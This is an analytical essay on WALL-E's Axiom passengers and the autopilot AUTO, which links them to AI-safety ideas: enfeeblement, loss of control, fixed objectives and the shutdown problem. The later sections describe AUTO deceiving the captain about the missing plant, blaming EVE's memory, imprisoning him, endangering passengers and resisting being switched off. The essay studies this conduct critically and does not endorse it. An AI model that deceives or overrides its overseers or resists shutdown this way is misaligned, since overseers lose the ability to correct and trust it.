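# WALL-E's Axiom passengers, the AUTO autopilot and the fear of human enfeeblement

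## What happens aboard the Axiom?

*WALL-E* is a 2008 animated science fiction film from Pixar, directed by Andrew Stanton, who wrote the screenplay with Jim Reardon. WALL-E is a small trash-compacting robot, the last one still working on an Earth that people have covered in garbage and abandoned. Their descendants live on the Axiom, an automated starship the size of a city, where robots feed, dress and carry them and an autopilot called AUTO steers the ship. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, have used the passengers to illustrate what could happen to people if machines served them well and did everything for them.

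### The five-year cruise

In the film's history, a single corporation, Buy n Large, runs every part of life on Earth, including government, and an aide addresses its chief executive, Shelby Forthright, as "Mr. President". When the trash becomes unmanageable early in the twenty-second century, Buy n Large sells the evacuation as a five-year holiday in space. Starliners will take everyone away while an army of WALL-E robots cleans up. In an advertisement for the Axiom, the finest ship in the fleet, an announcer promises an automated crew on call around the clock and hoverchairs so that even Grandma can join the fun. "There's no need to walk!" he says. At this stage, the chairs are a convenience for people who find walking hard.

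The ship leaves around 2105. By 2110, when the passengers are due home, the cleanup has failed. A haggard Forthright records a message for the fleet's autopilots only. He tells them that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable and that it will be easier for everyone to stay in space than to try to fix the problem. He then issues directive A113, which orders the autopilots to "take control of everything" and never return to Earth. (The number is an in-joke, after a classroom at the California Institute of the Arts, where several Pixar directors studied.) Forthright repeats the order not to return, pulls on a gas mask and runs.

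The order forbids the ships to return to Earth and transfers command from the captains to the autopilots without the captains' knowledge. But nobody cancels the earlier arrangements. The Axiom still sends probes to Earth every year to look for plant life, and if one finds any, an older, much more cheerful recording of Forthright will congratulate the captain and explain how to take everyone home. For almost seven centuries, the ship has two contradictory sets of instructions from Forthright, and only AUTO has seen both.

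### A passenger's day

By 2805 nobody aboard has known any other life. Passengers spend the day lying back in hoverchairs that follow lit lines on the floor. A holographic screen floats inches from each passenger's face, and the headrest blocks the view to either side. The restaurants have different themes but all serve lunch in the same jumbo plastic cup. A robot opens an umbrella when someone by the pool claps and says "Shade". When the ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, passengers press a button and their jumpsuits change color. A dome overhead simulates the sky, with the Buy n Large logo on the sun. In the nursery, a robot teaches toddlers in hover rings that A is for Axiom and B is for Buy n Large, "your very best friend".

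Pixar drew the passengers as very large babies, round and soft, with legs that cannot hold them up. They are not exactly unhappy. Early on, two friends talk by screen although their chairs are side by side. One suggests hitting virtual golf balls into space, but the other doesn't want to because they did that yesterday. Asked what he wants to do instead, he says, "I don't know. Something."

The service never fails. When a passenger named John leans too far to hand off an empty cup and falls out of his chair, steward robots reach him almost immediately, ask him to remain stationary and redirect traffic around him. He lies on his back calling for help while the other passengers glide past without seeing him. WALL-E, a stowaway who followed a probe called EVE from Earth and has no lit line to keep to, picks him up.

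WALL-E also frees Mary, by accident. He breaks her headrest while trying to squeeze past her on a monorail, and her screen goes dark. She looks around at the ship she has lived on all her life and says, "I didn't know we had a pool!" Later she stops at a window to watch the stars, bumps into John's chair, and reaches over to his armrest to switch off his screen so he can see them too. Their hands touch. That night they splash about in the pool over the objections of a robot lifeguard. In its character notes, Pixar describes the change modestly, saying that each realizes the other exists and that there may be more to life than floating around on deck chairs. No rule had kept them from finding this out, and they could always have turned off their screens with the switch on the armrest.

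### The captain's duties

Captain McCrea is nominally in command of the Axiom. He sleeps past noon, and robots massage, groom and dress him while his bed turns into a hoverchair. On the bridge, the chair carries him along the console as he asks for a status report, from the temperature of the reactor core to the acidity of the jacuzzi, and the ship's computer answers "Unchanged" each time. Pixar calls these his "uneventful duties", and they involve little more than checking with AUTO that it has everything under control.

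The captain does care about one task, the morning announcements, which he calls "the one thing I get to do on this ship". On the day the story reaches the bridge, he has overslept and missed them, so he turns a dial to move the artificial sun back from midday to dawn. Around the pool, the lunch cups become breakfast cups. He tells the passengers that it is the 700th anniversary of their five-year cruise, and that their forefathers would be proud to know they are still doing the exact same thing. His voice drops as he hears himself say it.

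AUTO, the autopilot, has piloted the Axiom for the whole voyage. It is shaped like a ship's wheel, with a single camera eye, and moves around the bridge on ceiling rails. It receives the returning probes, directs the steward robots, and can cut power and communications to the captain's cabin. Portraits of past captains hang in the cabin, each rounder than the one before, and AUTO appears in the background of every portrait.

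### The plant, the order and the mutiny

EVE is the first probe to return with a positive result, a living seedling that WALL-E found in the trash on Earth. AUTO scans EVE, the characters "A113" light up in its lens, and it exchanges signals with GO-4, a small robot that works for it. Meanwhile, the captain has pressed a flashing button and started the cheerful recording. He learns that the ship will navigate home by itself once he places the plant in a machine called the holo-detector. A paper manual slides out of the console. The captain, who has never handled a book, mistakes the word "manual" for the name Manuel and asks it for instructions, until AUTO opens the cover for him.

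When Captain McCrea has EVE opened, the plant is gone. AUTO correctly reports that the probe contains no specimen but falsely claims that its memory is faulty. McCrea, privately relieved, declares a false alarm and sends EVE for repairs.

The captain changes his mind after WALL-E leaves a clump of dirt in his palm. He asks the computer to analyze it, and one of the names it gives is "earth". He asks it to define "earth", then "sea", and is still asking for definitions late in the evening, delighted by farms, where he believes people grew pizza. AUTO switches off his screen and wishes him good night. Once it has gone, he whispers to the computer, asking it to define dancing.

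GO-4, which had taken the plant, puts it in an escape pod and launches the pod to self-destruct, but WALL-E is inside and gets out in time with the plant. EVE carries it up a trash chute to Captain McCrea's cabin. McCrea plays back her recordings of Earth and sees a ruined planet with no blue sky or grass. After seeing this and watering the plant, which has begun to wilt, he decides the ship has to go back.

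McCrea calls AUTO and tells it to start the holo-detector. AUTO asks for the plant instead, and then insists. It tells him that they cannot go home and that the reason is classified. McCrea orders it to explain, and AUTO obeys by playing him Forthright's secret message of 2110.

McCrea replies that the message is nearly 700 years old and things have changed. He holds up the plant as proof that Forthright was wrong. "Irrelevant, Captain," AUTO answers. McCrea protests that doing nothing is all anyone on the ship has ever done. AUTO tells him that on the Axiom he will survive. "I don't want to survive!" McCrea says. "I want to live!" But AUTO must follow its directive. McCrea then countermands the directive, saying that he is the captain and they are going home today.

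GO-4 snatches the plant. In the scuffle, AUTO electrocutes WALL-E and has him and EVE dropped down the chute to the garbage hold. AUTO confines the captain to his cabin and cuts the power while the captain shouts about mutiny.

McCrea escapes using what he has learned in a day. He rewires his console, broadcasts an appeal to EVE and WALL-E to bring the plant to the main deck, and lures AUTO to his cabin by standing in front of a projected picture of the seedling and pretending to hold it. He grabs the wheel, and AUTO drags him up to the bridge, where he hits the button that raises the holo-detector. Every hoverchair carries its passenger to the deck, asleep or awake, and the passengers can't stop it. AUTO spins and tips the ship sideways. The passengers slide out of their chairs into a heap, catching at one another's hands, and John and Mary deliberately let go to catch the falling toddlers.

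AUTO then forces the holo-detector back down, crushing WALL-E, who has wedged himself beneath its rim. McCrea sees this on a screen, braces himself against the floor and gets to his feet. The passengers, watching the bridge on giant screens, gasp and then cheer. McCrea can now reach the switch high on AUTO's column that selects automatic or manual control. He says, "Auto, you are relieved of duty," and switches it to manual. He levels the ship by hand, people and robots pass the plant along to EVE, and the Axiom jumps to Earth. The passengers walk off, wobbling. The captain shows a group of children how to water a seedling and promises them vegetable plants and pizza plants. The closing credits show people and robots rebuilding.

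### Passengers or autopilot

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. One of its main concerns is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want from it. People in this field tend to focus on one of two things in *WALL-E*.

Some see the passengers as an example of enfeeblement, the loss of skill, knowledge, strength or drive that occurs when machines act for people. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, credits the term to Russell, who warns that people could gradually lose the know-how to maintain their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), include any scenario in which the assistance or interference of AI systems makes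 people physically or mentally weaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds a loss of agency and stresses that it happens slowly, through countless small decisions to delegate. People aboard the Axiom fit all of these definitions. John cannot stand, the captain cannot open a book, and a man who is tired of virtual golf cannot think of anything he would rather do.

Dan Hendrycks cites the film in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) as an example of what AI systems could do to people by being highly helpful. On this reading, the passengers can become enfeebled without anything going wrong with the machines. The drink robots and chairs do what the passengers ask every day for seven hundred years.

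The other reading starts from AUTO. A blog post, *A festive muse on the central alignment problem of WALL-E* (2023), compares the fleet to a modern armed force, in which the captain has the highest rank on his ship but whoever commands the fleet outranks him. In this comparison, AUTO is still carrying out the fleet's last order. The problem in this reading is a machine that obeys an order long after the facts behind it have changed and the man who gave it has died, and that deceives and then imprisons the captain when he tries to change it.

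AI safety researchers generally treat these as separate problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, as a malfunction risk. It classes risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, as systemic. AUTO fits the first category only loosely. McCrea tells the passengers during the fight that there is "a slight malfunction" with the autopilot, but AUTO is doing exactly what Buy n Large told it to, and people can regain control using a switch on its column.

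The passengers' dependence and AUTO's refusal to defer to the captain are separate problems, and either could exist without the other. If AUTO did defer to the captain, the passengers would still spend their lives in their chairs, and the captain would have no orders he wanted to give. A fit and curious crew would still have an autopilot with the same directive, though they might have asked about Earth centuries earlier and would have had less trouble reaching the switch that turns AUTO off.

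## Why did Pixar draw the passengers as large babies, and what did critics object to?

Andrew Stanton thought of the robot years before he thought of the passengers. At a lunch in 1994, while Pixar was finishing *Toy Story*, he asked his colleagues what would happen if people left Earth and somebody forgot to turn off the last robot. He and Pete Docter worked on the idea for two months in 1995 and shelved it, and Stanton took it up again in 2002. He wanted two robots to fall in love and improve the world by doing so. In *Andrew Stanton Gives Up the Goods on WALL-E and JOHN CARTER*, a 2008 interview with Capone of the film site Ain't It Cool News, he said that for a long time he "didn't really care so much for the specifics of humanity". But WALL-E had to find people somewhere and look more alive than they did.

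### The Gels

In an early version, the Axiom carried what seemed to be aliens, which Pixar called Gels. They were green, see-through and boneless, with no legs. Their royal family gave a ball in a castle on a lake at the back of the ship. The Gels were cruel, and WALL-E's arrival set off a robot revolt against them in the style of *Spartacus*, the 1960 film about a slave uprising in ancient Rome. The audience would learn only at the end that the Gels were what humanity had become. Stanton compared this to *Planet of the Apes* (1968), in which an astronaut stranded on a planet run by apes discovers that it is Earth.

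The Gels spoke gibberish. In a 2022 interview, Your Hippo's *Andrew Stanton Remembers When ‘Nobody Wanted to Make’ Wall-E*, Stanton recalled wanting people to watch the second act as they would "a foreign film without the subtitles". He also remembered that the Gels had fruit for eyes.

The passengers' bodies were based partly on advice from James Hicks, a physiologist at the University of California, Irvine. Stanton described him to interviewers as an adviser to NASA. UCI News' *'WALL-E' and the professor* describes him more modestly, as a researcher who studies the hearts and lungs of air-breathing vertebrates and keeps young alligators in his lab. Pixar's producers first called a colleague of his who had advised on *Finding Nemo*, and the colleague referred them to Hicks. Hicks said they wanted someone who could explain the subject, not "the No. 1 expert in the field." He lectured the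 crew for more than two hours on disuse atrophy, the wasting of muscle and bone that no longer have to carry a load. He told them that after centuries of weightlessness, people would look like blobs and could hardly lift a finger without robots to help.

Stanton has given two accounts of the order of events. In 2008, he told Capone that he made people into Jell-O because of what the consultants had said about bones, and he gave much the same story in CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*. In 2022, he remembered inventing the aliens first and getting the research afterwards, in 2006. The earlier account is probably more reliable, since he gave it within months of finishing the film. In both accounts, he liked the science because it suited people who already had everything done for them.

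The Gels didn't work because viewers had spent the first act learning to follow two beeping robots and then had to learn another language. The story also turned silly once it reached space. Stanton says he gave up on the idea about a year and a half in.

### Babies who learn to stand

The artists kept the Gels but gradually made them more human. They added a nose and ears so that the audience would recognize something, then fingers, legs and clothes, until the creatures looked like overgrown infants. They studied sea lions for the blubber. They noticed that a baby's fat is tighter than an adult's, and gave the passengers that texture.

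Peter Gabriel, who sang the film's closing song, gave Stanton a scientific term for the passengers' babyish bodies, neoteny, which means keeping juvenile features into adulthood. Stanton explained that a body that never has to plant a field or fetch groceries has no reason to grow past the baby stage. This is loose biology, because a child's body doesn't stop developing for lack of future physical work, and parents who never use their legs don't pass weak legs on to their children. For neoteny to evolve, babyish adults would have to leave more descendants than other adults over many generations, and the passengers' seven centuries in space amount to fewer than thirty.

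Drawing the passengers as babies helped the story more than the science, because babies grow up. In *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall•E’* (2008), an interview that Disney supplied to Movie Mom, Stanton said he fell in love with the idea of taking humanity from infant to toddler. That is why so much of the film's ending involves standing and walking. Captain McCrea has to stand to reach AUTO's switch, and the passengers wobble down the ramp onto Earth like children taking their first steps.

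Stanton also changed McCrea, the captain, who was dimmer in earlier drafts and wore his cap upside down until he turned it the right way up to confront AUTO. Stanton thought an audience wouldn't care about a stupid man, so he wanted one whom nobody had ever challenged. In the finished film, the cap sits loosely on McCrea's head, and he pulls it tight when he takes command. The change matters to anyone who uses the film to think about dependence, because it means McCrea had the ability all along but no occasion to use it.

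The designers went on cruises to research the ship. Ralph Eggleston, the production designer, told Animation Art Conservation that every room and restaurant they saw had a theme, and that the crews were so international that signs behind the scenes used pictures instead of words. The team also visited Las Vegas to study artificial light. Eggleston then designed the Axiom as if he were an interior decorator working for Buy n Large, a company that wanted to make leaving Earth less unpleasant by giving passengers everything they wanted. He lit Earth romantically to match WALL-E's feelings, and lit the Axiom as he thought the company would have, which made it sterile.

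### What Stanton said it was about

In 2008, Stanton told interviewers that the film's theme was "irrational love defeats life's programming". WALL-E and EVE are literally programmed, while people's programming is their habits. He told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that routines distract people until they stop connecting with whoever is next to them, and that relationships with God and other people are the point of living. The passengers came from his asking himself whether people would still reach out to each other if someone had taken care of their food and health and left them with nothing but a "perpetual vacation" to fill their time.

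Andrew Stanton denied setting out to make a film about consumerism. He told Overstreet (2008) that he was pushing against anything that goes to an extreme, and that he had worked out the plot backwards. He wanted a lonely robot with a lowly job, and chose collecting trash because trash is easy to understand without dialogue. He then needed a reason for all the trash and decided, "Well, we just bought too much."

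Eleven days before the film opened, however, Stanton told Groucho (2008), in *Andrew Stanton*, that buying things is one of the ways people distract themselves from truly living. In the Disney interview, he said that he happened to pick "retail therapy" and electronics, and that any other habit would have worked. Some critics thought he was being evasive, and Patheos' *We are all robots in need of love* names two who questioned his honesty, Devin Faraci and Jeffrey Wells.

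Stanton's account of the order in which the ideas came is believable, since he had the robot in 1994 and was still redesigning the people more than a decade later. He may have started without a message about buying too much, but Pixar worked one into the film in detail. Eggleston described the city on Earth as "consumerism run amok", a place where advertising had become more important than the product, and said the team enjoyed taking that as far as they could.

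Stanton denied very little when the subject was technology. When Capone described friends sitting side by side at a concert, each on a BlackBerry, Stanton answered, "It's not going to happen; it's happening!" He compared the passengers to himself, walking past the television six times to look for the remote when he could have pressed the button on the set. In 2022 he recalled that Pixar's staff got iPhones about halfway through production. After a day with his, it reminded him of smoking, which had also given him something to do while he waited on a bench.

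Several reviewers took the film as a warning about technology as soon as it came out. Josh Hurst, in a review that Overstreet excerpts, wrote that the film was on one level about technology, that its picture "is not a pretty one", and that people could believably be heading toward its future. Megan Basham, in WORLD, thought environmentalism was only the surface. She thought the film was about how technology distances people from the wonder of creation, and how the passengers have come to worship leisure because they live to be cared for. The journalist Rod Dreher described the passengers as slaves of technology and of their own appetites, but said the film wasn't Luddite, since it leaves room for machines that help people flourish.

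So people who worry about AI did not have to distort the film much to use it, but they did change what the passengers are supposed to have lost. Stanton and these reviewers minded most that John and Mary had stopped noticing other people, the stars and (for the religious among them) God. Stuart Russell worries about whether anyone aboard could still run a civilization, which was secondary for Stanton and the reviewers but not for the first audiences.

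### Would they have died out?

Pixar showed an unfinished version to a test audience in 2007, and Stanton felt that about half of them expected the humans to die out soon after the ship landed. That was reasonable, because in the last scene the passengers can barely walk, the planet has only one known seedling, and the captain knows so little about farming that he thinks pizza grows on plants.

Stanton kept the landing and had Jim Capobianco direct an animated sequence for the end credits. Capobianco told Art of the Title's *WALL·E* that the sequence's main goal was "to finish the story" and show that the humans would survive. It follows the history of civilization and art together. People and robots make fire in scenes drawn like cave paintings, then dig and plant in the styles of Egyptian hieroglyphs and Greek pottery. The styles continue through the Renaissance to Turner, Seurat and Van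 Gogh, by which time the vegetation has fully returned. The animator Alexander Woo and his colleagues drew up a list of milestones that also included trade, the division of labor and architecture. They decided to stop somewhere before the industrial revolution because they didn't want the second Earth to end up like the first.

The credits settle what happens in the story, but they do little to answer the doubt that the passengers could feed themselves, because they skip the process of relearning and show only its results. They don't show anyone starving in the first winter. The robots are also there throughout, and it's hard to tell from the drawings how much of the work would get done without them. A viewer who started with that doubt could watch the whole sequence and conclude that the robots had fed the passengers.

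### The objection to the fat jokes

Daniel Engber made the best-known attack on the passengers' design in *Fat-E*, published in Slate in 2008. He admired the animation but thought the satire was simple-minded. He read the film as treating obesity and environmental collapse as symptoms of the same disease, affluence, so that a fat body stands for a greedy culture. The comparison only works if the audience already believes that fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. Pixar plays to that belief by showing passengers who drink cupcakes from a cup, can barely read and thrash about when they fall over.

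He made two factual arguments against it. The first was that body weight depends more on genes than on behavior, since differences in DNA explain as much as 80 percent of its variation in humans, about the same as for height. The second was that obesity was most common among the poorest Americans, who consume less than thin, rich ones and are less likely to drive Hummers or fly from coast to coast. In his view, well-off environmentalists were blaming the planet's troubles on the bodies of people who had done less to cause them.

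The blogger Trailhobbit (2008) describes a letter to Pixar from a woman, presumably fat herself, who had left the theater crying and denounced the portrayal of the passengers.

The genetic argument is the weak part of Engber's criticism. As Grist replied, the 80 percent figure applies to people living in the same environment, and it can't explain why obesity rates had risen sharply over a few decades, when genes had hardly changed. The same is true of Engber's own comparison, height, since tall parents have tall children but whole populations have grown taller as their diets improved. The captains' portraits show the effect of the environment aboard the Axiom. Genes could account for every difference in size among the passengers, while the chairs and liquid lunches accounted for all of them being so large.

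This reply answers the objection to the film's biology but not Engber's main complaint, which was about the purpose the bodies serve in the story. Scholars in fat studies, which examines how societies treat fat people and what they take fatness to mean, also have reason to distrust the environmental explanation. It blames the surroundings instead of the person, but it still treats a fat body as evidence that something has gone wrong, and the consequences of that view fall more heavily on people with less money and status.

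Stanton denied that he had drawn fat people. "I actually tried to avoid obesity," he said in an interview quoted in Science Fiction Biology's *WALL-E* (2008). He wanted blobs and babies, though he conceded to Capone that he knew he was "skirting into the same territory". The design history supports his account of his intentions, since the passengers did evolve from boneless jelly, but it doesn't do much to answer the critics, who saw obesity. Dana Stevens, who admired the film, described "obese, infantile consumers" and called them Americans. Kyle Smith of the New York Post, who disliked it, wrote of idiots "too fat to walk". Even Eggleston, explaining the design sympathetically, called the passengers "slovenly big babies", a judgment of their character that bone loss doesn't justify.

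The passengers' behavior is a better defense of the film. None of them chose this life, and the film blames Buy n Large, which sold it to their ancestors. Once something interrupts their routine, they are curious, kind and fairly brave, without having to lose weight first. McCrea stays up late asking about farms, and John and Mary risk their own safety to catch other people's children. Pixar uses the passengers' size for laughs in the first half hour aboard, then mostly stops. Engber wanted more than that, but he didn't give the film enough credit for what it did.

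### Can bone loss explain the bodies?

When viewers complained, Disney and Pixar went back to Hicks and asked him to defend the film. He told UCI News that the shrunken limbs and weight gain were "just a response to not being able to move around". Pixar had also put a version of this explanation in the film. In the cheerful recording, Forthright warns the captain, McCrea, that microgravity, the near-weightlessness of orbit, may have caused slight bone loss, and suggests a few laps of the ship's jogging track, which McCrea is surprised to learn exists.

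Forthright plays down a real danger when he calls the bone loss "slight." Hicks gave figures of 1 percent of bone density a month and 2 percent of muscle mass a week. Science Fiction Biology reports that studies of crews who spent many months on the Russian space station Mir found average bone losses of 1 to 2 percent a month, and that the volume of blood can fall by 20 percent in weightlessness. Even on the original five-year cruise, a passenger losing 1 percent of the remaining bone each month would have lost 45 percent of their bone in total. At 2 percent a month, the loss would have been 70 percent.

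The muscle figure shows why such rates shouldn't be extrapolated over long periods. A loss of two percent a week compounds to about 65 percent in a year. But Valeri Polyakov, a Russian physician who exercised throughout his 437 days on Mir in 1994 and 1995, walked the few steps from the capsule to a chair when he landed. Discover's *WALL-E’s Right* notes that crews follow a strenuous exercise regime to hold off the loss of muscle and bone. The rate Hicks quoted can't hold for a year in someone who trains every day. There is no long record for people who never exercise in space, as on the Axiom, because no space agency would allow it.

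Bone loss is not inherited, so it should not accumulate across generations over seven hundred years. A child raised in weightlessness might never develop a normal skeleton, though nobody has tested this. Even so, the damage should look much the same in 2805 as in 2205, whereas the portraits of the captains show it getting steadily worse.

The larger difficulty is that the Axiom has gravity. Hicks noticed this when he saw people fall out of their chairs in the finished film, and he suggested that the ship might have an artificial gravity device. If it does, weightlessness can't be what weakened the passengers, and the remaining cause is that they lie down all day. That alone would do a good deal of harm, since patients confined to bed also lose muscle and bone. It would also leave the passengers weaker than the film shows. Rochfort (2014), writing for a student science publication at the University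 of California, San Diego, thought it unlikely that people with such atrophied muscles could walk aboard the ship, let alone on Earth.

These figures don't account for the passengers' fat, either. Weightlessness thins bone and muscle and pushes fluid toward the head, which makes an astronaut's face swell, but getting fat takes food and idleness. The New York Review of Books cites both causes, blaming the passengers' shape on "low gravity and nonstop pampering". Bone loss explains how Pixar arrived at the design, but it doesn't answer Engber, because once the gravity is on, comfort and inactivity are again the film's explanation for why these people are fat and helpless.

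### The chairs

Wheelchair users have grounds for a separate objection. The film uses the powered chair as a sign of everything that has gone wrong with people, and it shows that the captain has recovered by having him stand up. For someone who can't stand, a powered chair is a way to get to work or leave the house. The ending leaves these people out. The passengers walk off the ship, and on the new Earth nobody seems to need a chair or asks whether anyone else does.

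Scholars in disability studies often distinguish an impairment, such as weak legs, from a disability, which they trace to stairs, narrow doors and other people's assumptions. By that standard the Axiom is extremely accessible, because every route and service suits a person who can't walk. Buy n Large even advertised the chairs as a way for Grandma to join in. Pixar treats this arrangement as a trap, and a viewer could easily conclude that accessibility is to blame.

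A fair reply to the critics is that the chairs would be harmless without their fixed routes, screens and headrests. Mary becomes aware of her surroundings almost entirely while still seated. WALL-E, the most independent character in the film, doesn't walk either. He moves on treads, an idea the designers took from a wheelchair that had treads instead of wheels and could go wherever its user wanted. Creative Bloq's *WALL•E* reports that Pixar consulted the manufacturer of a "tank wheelchair" built for rough ground.

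That defense works better for the first hour than for the last twenty minutes. Stanton wanted humanity to grow up and stand on its own two feet, which he meant as a metaphor, but he then showed a man literally standing up while a crowd cheered. McCrea had to reach a high switch for the plot to work, but he could have reached it some other way, and the film would have lost only the metaphor.

### Who is missing from the ship

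*Dystopian Technologies in Pixar's WALL-E*, a New York University essay published in Confluence, asks who got to leave Earth, a question the film passes over. The essay notes that the captain and most of the passengers are white Americans, and that the passengers live like wealthy people. Robots do all the serving. On Earth, immigrants and people of color do much of that work, and the essay asks what became of them. It shares Engber's view of the fat-and-lazy image, calling it largely false and a product of fatphobia and economic elitism, but also finds it useful as a criticism of a life spent in front of screens.

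One can answer from the plot that Buy n Large claimed to be evacuating everyone, that the Axiom was the finest ship in a fleet, and that the others may have carried different people in less comfort. But the film never shows life on the other ships, and nobody aboard the Axiom mentions them.

The design history shows that Pixar started with inequality and took it out. The Gels had a royal family and a robot underclass that rose against them. Eggleston's Axiom had three classes of passenger. Economy, at the rear, was gray and boxy, with more apartments to the square foot, packed around a plain central mall. Coach curved in S shapes to draw shoppers around the next corner. Premiere class, at the front, was a spa in cream, turquoise and tan that led to the captain's quarters. Eggleston said that the classes had once mattered more to the story. As the romance between WALL-E and EVE took over,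 they were reduced to showing the audience which part of the ship it was looking at. The three sets remain in the finished film, but the same sort of people float through all of them.

The story does depend on the absence of human staff. On the cruise liners that Eggleston's team visited, a large international crew worked out of sight to keep the passengers comfortable. The Axiom has the same restaurants and poolside service, with robots in place of the crew. The essay's author reads this as treating service workers as disposable, and it's true that no one in the film thinks about them. Their absence also makes the passengers' position new. Rich people have lived on other people's work for thousands of years, and many could not have cooked a meal or sailed the ship they were traveling on, but the cooks and sailors could, and they taught their successors. On the Axiom, only machines have these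 skills.

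## Why does AUTO refuse the captain's order?

The one reason AUTO gives Captain McCrea for refusing to take the ship home is that it has orders. Those orders are A113, which Shelby Forthright calls an "override directive" in the *WALL-E* script. A113 bans any return to Earth, which Forthright says can no longer support life, and requires the autopilots to take control of everything.

### Who is in command?

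Taken literally, the order to take control of "everything" gives AUTO the ship and leaves nothing for a captain to command. But AUTO doesn't behave like a new commander. It never tells McCrea that he isn't the captain. It calls him "sir", wakes him when a probe comes back, and asks for the plant before demanding it. When McCrea orders it to tell him what is classified, it says "Aye-aye, sir" and plays a message labelled for autopilots only.

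AUTO seems to rank the ban on returning to Earth above the captain's orders, and the captain's orders above secrecy. A113 gives AUTO control of the whole ship, but AUTO uses that control against McCrea only when he wants something the ban forbids. As far as anyone aboard knows, no captain had wanted such a thing in seven centuries, so AUTO had appeared obedient.

### Mutiny or obedience

McCrea calls this mutiny. From his point of view it is, but mutineers usually want something for themselves, and AUTO wants only what it has wanted since 2110. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) cites an old example of a household robot that agrees to fetch a beer and later explains that it decided to do something else. AUTO has the opposite fault, because it keeps to the order it was given. A rebel would have kept the secret message hidden, but AUTO hurts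 its own cause by playing it, which shows McCrea that the order is almost 700 years old and rests on a claim he can dispute with the plant in his lap. The study-guide site Shmoop hesitates to call AUTO the film's bad guy and says its biggest failure is a lack of critical thinking or choice.

AUTO's fight to stay switched on doesn't show that it values its own life. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine with any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task that way. *The shutdown problem* (2024) makes the difficulty more precise with three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

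A second explanation is that Forthright outranks the captain. The blog post *A festive muse on the central alignment problem of WALL-E* compares him to a fleet commander, and adds that nobody seems to have programmed AUTO to cope with a change of leadership. Forthright is dead, he set no expiry date, and nobody alive has the authority to withdraw his order. This explains why McCrea can't replace the order with his own, but not why AUTO takes no interest in the plant. Suppose an admiral orders a ship to stay out of a port because of plague, and then dies. When the plague ends, a sensible officer with nobody left to ask would consider what the admiral had been trying to achieve. Forthright's aim is easy to work out, because he gave his reason in the same message as the order.

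AUTO responds to the plant with "Irrelevant, Captain." It accepts that the plant is real but says that this makes no difference. AUTO could fairly have objected that one seedling doesn't prove a whole planet habitable, or it could have proposed sending more probes. Either reply would have treated the state of the Earth as relevant to the decision. AUTO has what AI researchers call a fixed objective, a goal that a machine treats as complete and certain, so that no later evidence or instruction can revise it.

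AUTO puts the ban on returning to Earth ahead of the passengers' safety. It tips the ship on its side to stop McCrea, throwing thousands of people out of their chairs and sending a monorail car sliding toward them. AUTO does tell McCrea that on the Axiom he will survive, which seems to suggest that the passengers' safety is its real goal and staying in space only a means to it. But if so, the plant would be highly relevant to its decision, because it is evidence that people could live on Earth again.

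The blog post also offers a kinder reading of AUTO, in which the conflict is between humanity and Buy n Large, and the machine keeps serving the company long after its makers are gone. This reading has some merit, since Forthright chose the easier option on behalf of people he didn't consult. But AUTO never mentions the company's interests, and it's hard to say what those would be in 2805, when the film shows no sign of surviving management. A public health agency could have issued the same order for good reasons, and AUTO would have refused McCrea in the same words. The company's priorities explain why AUTO received such a bad objective, but its being fixed better explains why AUTO couldn't reconsider it.

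### The missing plant

AUTO starts deceiving McCrea before he gives any order it would have to refuse. It reports that Probe One has returned positive, as routine requires, but makes sure nothing will come of the report by having GO-4 take the plant before McCrea looks inside the probe.

Forthright doesn't mention plants or lying to captains in his message, and the only instruction to keep the order secret is the label on the recording. But hiding the plant follows from the ban on returning to Earth. The seedling is evidence, but it also activates the holo-detector, so AUTO has to keep it out of the machine whatever McCrea believes. AUTO goes further when it blames EVE's memory, since this only helps to stop McCrea from wondering where the plant went. Researchers call aims like these instrumental because a system adopts them to help with a goal it already has.

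GO-4 then tries to blow up the plant. If AUTO had doubted whether the order still made sense, the seedling would have been the most valuable object on the ship, because it was evidence that the order was wrong. But a machine that can't revise its objective gains nothing from such evidence, and the plant could send the ship home, which the order forbids.

The blog post raises the possibility that AUTO had secretly disposed of earlier plants. Nothing in the film rules this out, but AUTO's habit of reporting makes it less likely. Earlier captains would also have heard about a positive probe, and McCrea believes there has never been one. The post also compares AUTO to a system with goal misgeneralization, which has learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it later. The comparison is loose because AUTO's new goal came from Forthright, not from training.

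AUTO's red camera eye will remind many viewers of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Shmoop calls AUTO a dead ringer for HAL, and when McCrea gets to his feet, Pixar plays *Also sprach Zarathustra*, the music Kubrick's film made famous. The plots are also similar. HAL knows the true purpose of the mission when the two astronauts who are awake do not, and it reports a fault in a working antenna unit. When they plan to disconnect it, it kills everyone aboard except one man, who shuts it down by hand. *2001* doesn't settle why HAL acts this way. The sequel, *2010* (1984), attributes its behavior to conflicting instructions to report accurately and to keep the mission secret. AUTO also has conflicting instructions, both from the same man, but it shows no strain because it treats one of them as final.

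### What a more open-minded autopilot would do

A small calculation shows what AUTO gives up by ignoring the plant. The film offers no figures, so these are invented for illustration.

Suppose that before the probe returns, AUTO puts the chance that Earth is habitable at 0.01. Suppose also that a probe finds a plant with probability 0.9 if Earth is habitable and 0.001 if it isn't. Out of 100,000 such Earths, 1,000 would be habitable. Probes would find a plant on 900 of those and on 99 of the other 99,000. So when a probe finds a plant, the chance that Earth is habitable is 900 out of 999, or about 0.90.

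Now suppose that going home is worth +100 if Earth is habitable and -1,000 if it isn't, and that staying is worth 0. Returning at once has an expected gain of about 90 and an expected loss of about 99, for a total of about -9, so a cautious autopilot wouldn't turn the ship around immediately, even after finding the plant. But if the captain can tell whether Earth is habitable, leaving the decision to him is worth about +90, because he goes home only when it's safe.

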